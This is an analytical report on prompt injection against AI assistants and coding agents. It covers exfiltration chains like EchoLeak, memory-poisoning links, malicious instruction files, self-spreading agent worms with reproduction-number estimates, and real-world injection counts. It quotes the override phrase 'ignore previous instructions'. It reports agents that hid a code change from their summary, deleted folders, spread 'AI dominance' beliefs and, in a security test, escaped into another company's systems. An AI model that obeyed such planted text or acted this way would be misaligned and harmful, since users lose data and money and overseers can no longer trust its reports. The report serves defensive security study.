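An attacker who wants to reach a particular person's assistant can write to that person. The best-known example is EchoLeak, the vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct it as a chain of four steps:

1. The attacker sends an email worded like an ordinary business request, which gets past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections.
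2. The recipient later asks Copilot a question about work, and retrieval puts the email into the context window together with internal files.
3. Copilot follows the email and adds an image to its answer, with confidential data hidden in the image's web address.
4. The recipient's program loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker by way of a Microsoft service that the program trusts.

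People call this a zero-click attack because the recipient doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. But they do have to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email, so the retrieval bottleneck still applies. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot that worked in much the same way but sent the data only if the user clicked a link in the answer, which gave it one more way to fail.

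Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public knew about it, and customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft reported no known use of it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research when it had access to a user's Gmail. ShadowLeak sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have detected the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw within about two months of receiving a report of it.

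One email normally reaches one mailbox, but an attacker can send the same text to thousands of people who use the same assistant. For the attack to work on each person, the assistant has to retrieve the email from that person's mailbox. Chang and colleagues tested retrieval on a real archive of company email with ten typical questions. A planted email with a tuned prefix was almost always among the top five results. In one of the tasks, an email that copied the user's question reached the top five only about 60% of the time, partly because the agents reworded the question before searching.

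The attack's success depended on the software around the model. When a single agent running on GPT-4o read the email, it ran the attacker's program and gave away the user's login keys in 2–4% of runs. When several GPT-4o agents worked together, the best version of the attack succeeded in 80% of runs. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted it because it came from another agent, and that it had not received the email itself.

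A shared document can carry planted text to an assistant, as an email can, if the assistant searches the folder it is in. The text can reach everyone with access to that folder, and the document's owner can delete the document for all of them at once.

### Links that write the prompt

Most major assistants accept links that open a new conversation with the prompt already filled in. Websites use these links for "Summarize with AI" buttons. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some companies had added an instruction to these prompts, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first.

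Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, not criminals, and were promoting themselves. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools, including a free code package and website plugins, which their makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Such links exist for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, and Microsoft saw attempts aimed at several assistants.

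This figure counts attempts and doesn't measure how many people clicked or how often an assistant saved anything. Microsoft says effectiveness varied by platform and changed over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier in Copilot. The count may also miss some attempts, because the search Microsoft published for finding such links looks for words like "remember" and "trusted source".

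A link that pre-fills the prompt delivers the payload without retrieval, as if the user had typed it. Training a model to rank the user's instructions above those on web pages therefore doesn't help. The attacker needs users to click the link, and a button on a popular page can get many clicks.

### Saved memory

The companies wanted assistants to remember their instructions because many assistants now keep notes about a user between conversations. The software puts these notes into the context window of later conversations, where the assistant treats them as the user's own preferences. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) points out that a planted note affects every request that recalls it, for as long as the memory lasts. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the memory, since an assistant can write the note after reading a web page or file.

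Each time the assistant recalls a saved note, that counts as another encounter with the planted text. Suppose 1,000 people click a link, the assistant saves the note for 50 of them, and each of those 50 people has 40 relevant conversations before deleting it. The original 1,000 encounters then lead to 2,000 more.

Memory also makes the payload harder to remove, because the notes stay in visitors' accounts even if the website deletes the button. Users of Copilot and most other assistants can view and delete their saved memories, but someone who clicked a summary button weeks ago has little reason to check.

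### Code repositories and instruction files

Coding agents work in folders that contain other people's text. Many developers add a file of instructions for the agent to their project, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a coding agent combines its system prompt, any such instructions and the user's request into one initial prompt. A payload in an instruction file therefore reaches the model whatever the user asks for.

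Agents are not guaranteed to read the other files in a project. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which agents given no reminder opened a project's policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

In October 2026 the company Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains that a website can save a file there without asking, though nobody knows how this one arrived. When the researchers started OpenAI's Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it installed the attacker's software in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these attempts used a harmless stand-in for the real malware. To attack Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the researchers had to write a different file, which led it to hand over the user's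 login token about half the time.

The attack works only if the user starts the agent in the downloads folder. Codex must also trust that folder, which it does once the user has worked there. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, half of Forever's customers run an agent there at least sometimes, and Forever counted more than 1,300 starts of Claude Code in that folder. These figures come from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and one infected computer is not evidence of a mass campaign.

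Deleting the file isn't enough to clean up, because Codex had also changed its settings for the whole computer. Every later session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have no bug to patch, since the agents are meant to follow instruction files. Users have to find the file and the changed settings themselves.

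An attacker can reach more people by planting the text in a shared project. *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers added a note to the introductory file of a widely used library. The note recommended a script as a routine security check, and the script launched the attacker's program. The note worked unchanged on three Claude models and one from OpenAI, but only in an optional mode in which the agent approves its own commands. On a real project, the maintainers would first have to accept the change, or users would have to download the attacker's copy. On many public projects, though, anyone can file a bug report, and agents read those too. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a benchmark in which 66.5% of malicious reports got past every safeguard.

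A compromised library can also spread the text to every project that uses it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates a library that writes its own AGENTS.md when a developer builds the project. Following the instructions in that file, Codex added a five-minute delay to the program and didn't mention the delay in its summary. OpenAI replied that this adds little risk, because the attacker's code is already running on the machine. That is true of the initial break-in, but the file also let the attacker change the code the agent wrote and hide the change from the developer.

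Reading an instruction file doesn't always change what an agent does. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) used 36 programming tasks to test files with instructions to leave out security checks. The change in the share of secure solutions ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. It may be easier to make an agent take one specific step, such as installing a package, than to make all its code slightly worse.

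### Add-on registries

Users can also download ready-made instruction files and "skills", which are sets of instructions that an agent consults for a certain kind of task. In the tests that *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) describes, the agent looks at its skills during setup, before it writes any code. A malicious skill can therefore take effect early, even in a task the attacker knows nothing about.

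*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) considers an attacker who takes a useful instruction file, adds a payload and uploads it to a marketplace. The payload makes the agent use a malicious package in place of a particular genuine one. The attacker tunes the payload on their own agent, which may differ from the victim's. The paper assumes that users will download the file, and the attack's reach depends entirely on how many do.

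A registry can take down a malicious upload once somebody notices it. The package in the Forever case belonged to a campaign that went unnoticed for about two years on npm, a large public library of code. Taking down an upload also doesn't delete the copies people have already installed.

### Website chatbots built on shared plugins

Many small businesses set up their customer-service chatbot with another company's plugin. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 of these plugins and found them on 10,417 sites in web data from August 2024, and on 17,474 by April 2025. When the researchers checked 200 of the sites by hand, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

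Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 sites, had the visitor's browser send the whole conversation with each new message and never checked it for changes. A visitor could therefore forge earlier messages, and in most cases could make them appear to come from the developer. Kaya and colleagues tried to get the hidden system prompts of 300 live chatbots this way. A plain request worked in 1% of cases and a forged message in about 55%. The attack works on thousands of sites, but it affects only the attacker's own conversation, so it harms the site's owner rather than other visitors.

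A customer's review can reach other visitors through a shop's chatbot. Fifteen of the plugins collect text from the website for the chatbot to use in its answers, and they don't separate the shop's own text from what customers write. The researchers chose 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin and asked their chatbots about existing reviews, without planting anything. Thirteen chatbots gave details from the reviews. The true number may be higher, since some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

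Seven plugins also insert the collected text in the system role, which models are trained to trust most. One test used a simulated shop with a permissive system prompt and five OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. An attack planted in the website's text succeeded in 38% of runs when the software added the text as a separate system message, and in 8% when it put the text in the tool role.

A single review reaches only one shop's visitors, so an attacker who wants to reach a thousand shops has to post a thousand reviews. But as with a shared assistant, the attacker can test the attack on one installation of the plugin, and one fix to the plugin can protect many sites. After Kaya and colleagues reported the forged conversations, the maker of the most popular plugin, which was on about 7,600 sites, fixed the flaw. Malicious reviews are harder to deal with, because each shop has to find its own,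 and most of the plugins don't show the owner which text the chatbot retrieved.

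## Can a malicious prompt spread from one AI agent to another?

An attacker who plants a malicious prompt in a web page, an inbox or a code project reaches only the agents that read it there. A self-replicating prompt would remove this limit by making each compromised agent pass the prompt on to other agents.

For a malicious prompt to spread from one agent to another, the first agent has to read the payload and follow it, as in an ordinary injection. It also has to be able to write somewhere that other agents read, such as an outgoing email, a group chat or a shared document, and its copy of the payload has to still work on the next agent.

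### Getting an agent to copy the payload

In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, a worm named after the Morris worm, which copied itself across the early internet in 1988. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* calls it a laboratory demonstration. It targeted email assistants that used retrieval to help write replies. Schneier's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* quotes Nassi's explanation of how it worked. The attacker's email, which contains the malicious prompt, sits in the victim's mailbox until the assistant retrieves it to answer a question. The model then writes a reply that contains private data and a copy of the prompt. The recipient's own assistant stores this reply, where it can have the same effect. In a second version, the researchers hid the prompt in an image, which made the assistant forward the message.

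The same year, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari published *Prompt Infection*, in which a malicious prompt spread through direct messages between models working together in one system.

Both were research systems, but the copying step also works on newer models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack its other models, so that it could fix weaknesses before release. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI reported that this work had found self-replicating injections. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the announcement, the attacking model also had the goal of making its target repeat the injection in a public output.

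In the simplest example, a user asks an assistant to answer an email about a training session. The email contains a hidden request to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message at the end. The assistant does both, so its reply carries the request to the recipient. The harm is trivial, but the copying method is clever because quoting an email in a reply is common and reproduces the payload word for word. Another payload, disguised as a system warning, led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file.

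Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, points out that the examples show a single agent copying the injection, not a chain of agents passing it on. OpenAI also saw no effect outside simulated tool calls. The email and file attacks worked on research versions of the small model GPT-5.4-mini, and a more complicated attack through the messaging service Slack worked on GPT-5.5.

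Håkon Måløy also got a malicious prompt to copy itself in a commercial product, Microsoft's writing assistant Copilot for Word (Willison, 2026, *AI Worming through Word*). Hidden instructions in a source document could make Copilot alter the text it was drafting and copy the instructions into the new document. If someone later used that document as a source, the instructions could spread again, even without the attacker's original file.

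### The reproduction number

A chain of copies can still die out. Epidemiologists describe this with the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of further cases that one case causes. For agents, a simple version is

$$R = k \times p$$

where *k* is the number of other agents that read what a compromised agent writes, and *p* is the chance that each of them becomes compromised and able to pass the payload on. If five agents read it and each has a 40% chance, *R* is 2. One compromised agent leads to two more, then four, and after ten rounds the total is 2,047, as long as there are plenty of clean agents left.

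If *R* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the spread ends by itself, but the attacker may still gain a lot from it. One starting agent leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *R*) compromised agents, which is ten when *R* is 0.9. An attacker who compromises 1,000 agents directly would then end up with about 10,000.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimated *R* for OpenClaw, an open-source program with over 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw runs a personal agent that is always on and can take part in group chats. In one version of the attack, a compromised agent persuades another agent in the chat to add the payload to its own instruction file, which OpenClaw loads at every start. The second agent then runs the attacker's command each time it starts, and sends the payload to agents it talks to.

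The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models on an isolated network. The compromised agent had up to three attempts per trial, each with up to eight turns. A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the payload, ran the command after a restart and then included the payload in its answer to a harmless message. This happened in 40% of trials with Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, and in 84% with MiniMax-M2.5, the least resistant. Zhang and colleagues multiplied these rates by five contacts per agent, which gives an *R* of 2.0 to 4.2.

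*R* depends heavily on the assumption of five contacts. With two contacts, *R* for Kimi would be 0.8. *R* also depends on repeated attempts. The first attempt succeeded in 22% of trials with Kimi and 62% with MiniMax, so if each agent tried only once, five contacts would give an *R* of 1.1 for Kimi and 3.1 for MiniMax.

On the other hand, the definition of success excludes some agents that spread the payload. Kimi often saved the payload and refused to run the command, but still passed the payload on. Overall, it passed the payload on in 55% of trials, and counting all of them raises its *R* from 2.0 to 2.75. An agent can therefore infect others even if its owner blocks the harmful command.

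The paper gives another, much higher *R* of 21 to 32. The lower figures count new infections per infected agent in one cycle of interaction. The higher ones compare the rate of new infections with the rate of clean-up:

$$R_{\text{clean-up}} = \frac{\ln(1 + kp)}{-\ln(1 - \gamma)}$$

*γ* is the share of infected agents that people clean in each cycle, which the researchers set at 5%. The logarithms convert the per-cycle figures into continuous rates. For Kimi, the formula gives ln 3 divided by 0.051, or about 21. The result is large because an agent with a 5% chance of being cleaned each cycle stays infected for 20 cycles on average, and in the model it keeps infecting others throughout.

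The higher figure is closer to the usual meaning of *R*, which counts everyone a case infects before the infection ends. But it assumes that the agent keeps meeting new agents. An agent that always talks to the same five others can't infect more than five, however long it stays infected.

From these figures, Zhang and colleagues projected that the payload could reach nearly all of 40,000 agents running MiniMax within seven or eight cycles, but the longest chains they tested had five hops (successful transmissions to another agent). They expect slower spread in practice because real chats contain other messages and people who may notice an odd request to change a settings file.

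### Uneven contacts

Some agents have more contacts than others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports experiments that give a better idea of which agents infect which others. Each assistant in these experiments works for a single simulated person and has its own files and memory, and text passes between assistants only when their users exchange documents.

The attacker plants a payload in one document. The first assistant to read it saves the attacker's goal in its memory, along with an instruction about the documents it will write later. When its user asks for an unrelated report, the assistant puts the goal into the report and sends the report to an outside service that the attacker runs. The service adds a copy of the full payload and returns the file. The next assistant to read that report can repeat the cycle.

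The researchers tested four models in 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people. The attacker's goal ended up in the memory of 38% of assistants when they ran GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% with Kimi-K2.6, 85% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The goals ranged from preferring a brand of cola to repeatedly running the attacker's software.

In a larger test, the researchers ran each model in three groups of 30 people, starting with three poisoned documents. The attack reached 60–80% of the Luna assistants and 90–100% of those running the two most susceptible models. Assistants infected early each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average, *R*, later fell below 1 because fewer clean assistants were left to infect.

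This fall has to happen in a closed group, so it isn't a sign of resistance. Each infected assistant gets the payload from at most one other assistant, and those that read an original poisoned document get it from none. The average number of onward infections over a whole run is therefore always below 1. A larger population would take longer to run out of clean assistants.

Transmission was uneven. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Some of the 53% will have been infected late, when little time or few uninfected assistants were left. But each of the three largest spreaders had more assistants reading its documents than any other assistant in its run, so the number of readers mattered.

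An average can hide this effect. Suppose that 900 agents have two contacts each and 100 agents have 32, which makes an average of five. If *p* is 20%, multiplying the averages gives an *R* of 1. But a payload is more likely to reach the well-connected agents, because 64% of all contacts lead to one of them. An agent that the payload reaches has, on average, about 20 contacts besides the one that infected it, so *R* is about 4 in the early rounds. If the first agent is chosen at random, though, it probably has only two contacts, in which case it will infect nobody almost two-thirds of the time. Many attempts at a worm would therefore fail at once, and a few would spread widely.

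*R* also doesn't measure speed. In the larger groups, infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps, because clean assistants seldom read an infected document. Low exposure limited the spread in this experiment more than the assistants' resistance did. Depending on the model, 18–55% of the documents that clean assistants read carried the payload. When they read an infected document, they adopted the goal 69–100% of the time.

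### Mixed models

Every assistant in a simulated group ran the same model, and the researchers had tuned the payload to that model. Real groups use a wider mix of models. Suppose a payload works 80% of the time on a model that a fifth of agents use and never works on the others. With five contacts chosen at random, *R* is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the payload dies out. But if the agents running the susceptible model mostly exchange text with each other, as they would in a company that gives all its staff the same assistant, *R* inside that company can be as high as 5 × 0.8 = 4.

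Spreading across models is also harder than transferring an ordinary payload, because each model has to reproduce the payload as well as follow it. The surrounding software can be another barrier. Zhang and colleagues' original attack didn't work on Hermes, an agent program similar to OpenClaw. After they rewrote it for Hermes, it succeeded in 57% of trials with MiniMax, so Hermes shares the weakness. But a worm in real use would have to cross between the two programs without researchers rewriting it.

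In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared models using beliefs that agents try to spread to one another. They had six coding agents work on a shared project and gave one of them a system prompt that made it promote a cause, such as the welfare of whales or the dominance of AI over humans. This agent could only send messages. The researchers had another model repeatedly rewrite the system prompt and kept the versions that spread best. After 30 turns, a model judged each agent's memory file and counted the agent as infected only if the file clearly advocated the cause.

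In one run, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped their programming work to discuss whales and set up a project to preserve whale sounds. Harmless causes like this one spread on most models. The cause of AI dominance spread on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Few agents took up a cause when the first agent could message only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest.

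Briefly warning the agents about such ideas in their system prompt protected them almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise considers it easy to mitigate for now. It adds that ideas might spread through associations too subtle for a filter to catch, a possibility other researchers have begun to study.

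The result may not hold for payloads that look like routine work. Zhang and colleagues added the most specific warning they could find in public OpenClaw settings, which told agents never to change their own instruction files at a stranger's request. On four models, the warning lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. When it failed, the agent had often read the warning and the payload in the same file, given both the same authority, and followed the payload because its steps were more concrete. In *Mind Viruses*, the attack reached the other agents as messages from a colleague, which may be easier to distrust.

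Newer models seem to make the attacker's preparation harder, though not impossible. In the *Share-Borne AI Virus* experiments, the researchers needed 4,002 development runs to find a payload that spread on GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped after 571 runs on Grok 4.6 because of the cost. By then, the payload was reaching a second assistant about a fifth of the time, and the researchers warn that a longer search might have succeeded.

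### Imperfect copies

A model that paraphrases a payload may leave out the part that makes it spread. In the AgentWorm chains, a command from a "coordinator" could turn into a suggestion from a peer after a few hops, and the instructions became vaguer. When agents passed on the payload text themselves, 74% of hops succeeded on average. The figure was 86% when they shared a link to the attacker's web page and 96% when they recommended a malicious skill, because in both cases the payload stayed the same at every hop.

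If a copy either works fully or not at all, bad copying lowers *p*. But if each copy is a little more damaged than the last, *R* falls every round. Suppose *R* starts at 2 and drops by a fifth each round. The expected number of new infections per round is then 2, 3.2, 4.1, 4.2, 3.4, and it keeps falling after that. The spread looks like an epidemic for the first few rounds but dies out without anyone stopping it.

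An attacker can avoid this by keeping the full payload in one place, as with the web page, the skill and the outside service in the document experiments. But defenders could then stop new infections through that route by blocking a single address, and an assistant that can't contact unknown websites would never get the fresh copy.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that removing the service would weaken the attack without changing how it works, because the service only tidies up what the assistant has already written. The mechanism would stay the same, but the attack could weaken enough to bring *R* below 1. The paper's *R* of 1.3 to 2.1 comes from the version with the service, and the paper says that copies get worse with every hop when assistants have to reproduce the whole payload from memory. Word-for-word quotation, as in OpenAI's email example, needs neither a good memory nor an outside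 service. OpenAI's examples stop after one hop, so they don't show how many hops such a payload survives.

### Clean-up

Infected agents don't recover by themselves, at least in OpenClaw. The AgentWorm payload was still in the instruction file after five restarts in all 90 trials where this was checked, so somebody has to notice and remove it.

Zhang and colleagues calculated what would happen if people cleaned half the infected agents in each cycle instead of 5%. With five contacts per agent, 37–58% of agents would still be infected at any one time, depending on the model. With only one contact per agent, the payload would die out. The calculation assumes that a cleaned agent is as vulnerable as before. That is reasonable if the owner only deletes the payload, but not if a provider updates its model or filter, which would lower *p* for everyone.

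Sandboxing, in which an agent's tools run in a sealed-off part of the computer, prevents the infection from lasting. OpenClaw already has this option, and when the researchers switched it on, the payload never reached the real instruction file and no trial succeeded. None of the 82 readable settings files they found on GitHub had it enabled. This suggests that few users had turned it on, although people who publish their settings may not be typical.

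Cleaning the agents isn't enough if the payload is also in documents, because the next infected document can reinfect an assistant after a user wipes its memory. In one of the large document experiments, a single file infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps. Including the infections those assistants passed on, the file led to 22 of the run's 30 infections. The few documents that many people read are therefore the best to check first.

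### Spread outside experiments

None of these studies confirms that a self-replicating prompt has spread between agents in real use. *Share-Borne AI Virus* says such prompts are "no longer only a research construct", but it supports this with OpenAI's simulation results and with posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Moltbook would be a good place for a worm, since agents both read and write there. According to the paper, Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam reported 506 posts with prompt injections aimed at AI readers within 72 hours. This shows that people or agents were posting payloads. To show that a payload spread, someone would have to trace a case in which an agent read one of the posts, followed its instructions and reposted the payload as a result. The same count could also come from one person posting the same text hundreds of times.

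People also use the term "AI worm" for malware that uses a language model to break into computers. The attacker uses the model to look for flaws in a company's software, for example, and the victim doesn't need to use AI at all. A self-replicating prompt doesn't need to break in, because it misuses access that the victim has already given to an agent. Cross makes a similar distinction for an incident in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI security test escaped through an unknown software flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was a serious intrusion by AI agents, but it didn't involve a planted prompt taking over one agent after another.

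The two kinds of attack can be combined. One version of AgentWorm made each infected agent fetch new instructions from the attacker's website whenever the agent started. An attacker could use those instructions to install ordinary malware or to look for other computers on the same network, including any without an agent.

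## How much prompt injection is found in real use, and has it caused harm?

Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory is like the 506 injections on Moltbook, which somebody planted but which no agent is known to have obeyed. It helps to keep four kinds of evidence apart:

- Someone finds planted text, for example in the code of a web page.
- A model reads the text in the course of its work.
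- The model follows the instructions.
- The attacker gets something out of it, such as a password or money, at someone else's expense.

Anyone with enough computing power can search public pages for planted text. The other three events mostly happen in private conversations and on companies' own servers, where outsiders can't count them. So there is plenty of evidence that people plant injections, but very little about how often the injections work.

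### Planted text on the public web

The largest count is by Khodayari and colleagues, who searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", then removed tutorials, news articles and code examples that only discussed the subject. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, which appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million.

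Those pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample, so a typical affected site had the text on many pages. The researchers added 3,312 injections from two search engines for internet-connected servers, then sorted the total of 15,387 by wording into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of cases. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase, was on about half of all the affected sites, which suggests that their owners copied it from one source.

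Most of these people were not trying to steal from anyone. The table lists the purposes the researchers inferred from the wording of the injections. One injection can have several purposes, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
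| Detect AI bots, for example in sign-up forms | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secret data | 13 | 10 |

Many of the injections in the first three rows look like attempts by site owners to keep automated readers away or to spoil what they collect. Only 13 were attempts to obtain data, and nine of those targeted the model's system prompt. Another 157 contained commands, such as one to delete a database. These could do real damage if an agent with the right access ran them, but they were crude.

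In the Common Crawl data, site operators planted 81% of the injections. People who post listings, such as job advertisements, planted another 18%. Only 220 injections, or 2%, came from comments, forum posts and similar content. An attacker who wants to use other people's popular pages has to post on them, and few people did so in this data. Injections were also rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones.

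Planted text can stay up for a long time, though some disappears within months. The researchers checked older copies of the affected pages and found an injection in 93% of those from three months earlier and 66% of those from a year earlier. But the sample only includes pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so it leaves out any that were removed before then. When the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had gone, for example because a listing had closed or a form had changed.

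### Google's scan

In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which reports on its search of Common Crawl for prompt injections. Google first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, then had its Gemini model judge what each text was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page. People checked the results.

Google found mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI readers out. One hidden prompt, for example, told assistants to change their tone. A more malicious one sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, probably to waste their resources. A few prompts were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but Google thought the deletion command it examined was unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

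Google also reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give absolute numbers, so this could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Monthly Common Crawl snapshots also vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. The rise is a reason to keep counting, but two points in time are weak evidence of a trend.

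Both searches found that most planted text on the web is crude and that serious theft is rare. But they used similar methods on the same archive, so they would have missed many of the same things.

### What these searches miss

Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, so they could find only injections that used them. They report that 99% of the injections they found directly order the model to drop its task, but most of their search phrases were orders of that kind, so this result was almost inevitable. The search is probably most likely to miss the most carefully worded injections. For example, the friendly note from a colleague in OpenAI's example might not contain a single suspicious phrase. The search also covered only text, and it could miss injections in other languages or in encoded form.

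Common Crawl also omits pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawlers, which excludes most social media. It doesn't include email, private documents or company chats. By inspecting links in email traffic, for instance, Microsoft found companies planting instructions in assistants' memories. A website can also show an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and serve a clean page to an archive's crawler.

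Because of these gaps, eight pages per million is a minimum for the public web. It is not a sound basis for estimating rates in email or social media, where people have different reasons for planting text and different ways of doing it.

### What security companies report

Security companies can see some traffic that isn't in public archives. They also sell protection against the attacks they describe, and they choose which cases to publish.

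*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, describes 13 cases of prompt injection. Four tried to make an agent spend money, for example by sending $5,000 to the attacker or buying a pair of running shoes. Across all of Unit 42's detections, 28.6% aimed to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past an AI moderator. The report doesn't give the total number of detections.

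The most convincing case is a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fabricated comments. It contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement, hidden and encoded in different ways. Its creator had clearly put work into it and stood to make money. Unit 42 says that attackers are now "actively" using prompt injection as a weapon, and the page supports this claim to the extent that it shows them planting the text. But Unit 42 also says it knows of no confirmed case in which such a page fooled an AI ad reviewer in real use.

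Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security, another vendor, analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026 in a study of add-ons for agents. Among the components it flagged as suspicious, Ox found prompt injection or "tool poisoning", in which the attacker puts instructions into a tool's description, in 22% of MCP servers (which connect agents to outside tools) and 26% of agent skills. Because these percentages cover only flagged components, they don't measure the risk of installing an add-on at random. They also don't show how many people installed the bad ones.

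### Planted text on GitHub

The most careful count of actual attacks comes from GitHub, where agents now sort bug reports and review proposed changes. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examined 142.7 million issues (bug reports and requests), proposed code changes and comments.

The researchers first ran a phrase search on one month of data, which produced 123 candidates. Of these, 116 were false alarms, including many from ordinary English and 29 from security discussions that quoted an attack. The researchers then searched for hidden text instead of particular wording. GitHub items can contain comments that don't appear on the page but remain in the raw text, which most agents receive.

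About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, not counting routine software markers. Language models narrowed these to 13,141, but 60% of those were text that GitHub had copied from a project's own templates. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and found that 2,281 were aimed at AI.

Two-thirds of the instructions found were notes that projects had left for their own agents, for example to claim a task. Most of the rest set rules for contributors' agents or told AI reviewers what to write. Only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, or one in 3.3 million items. A search of the introductory files of two million popular projects added four attacks, two of which were copies in renamed projects.

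The language models labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but manual reviewers confirmed only 32 of these. The reviewers found the other 11 attacks among items that the models had put in a milder category. Attack counts that rely on a model's labels without manual review could therefore be far too high.

The 43 attacks were more purposeful than most of what Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. Nineteen were attempts to steal passwords or access tokens. Twenty-four addressed a specific agent that the targeted project was running, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read its configuration. In July 2026, someone filed what looked like a normal bug report with Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. A hidden part of the report addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by name and told it to copy an access token to a place where the token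 could leak.

Other attacks were more modest. One person posted the same bait issue in 11 of their own projects, telling any agent that worked on it to first star all of that person's projects. The owner of a small Discord game had a coding agent build features that players asked for, and one player requested a new command that would also secretly award them a million points.

Security researchers may have written some of the 43. Nakibly and Babo excluded harmless tests that were labelled as such, but they kept any that sent data to a collection service, because a real attacker could use the same service. They also kept those that were labelled as tests but contained instructions to run commands.

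The 2,281 findings in 142.7 million items amount to about 16 per million. Nakibly and Babo compare this with 13 per million pages on the open web, but that figure includes the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found through the two server search engines. The rate in Common Crawl alone is ten per million. Either comparison is loose, because the GitHub findings are mostly instructions from projects to their own agents. For the same reason, although the overall rate doubled between June and September 2026, this isn't evidence that attacks doubled.

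### Do models read it and follow it?

Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 summarising trials using 100 of the injections and four page formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 trials (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. Across all models, it was 3.9% with plain text and 0.2–1.1% with formats that kept the page's structure.

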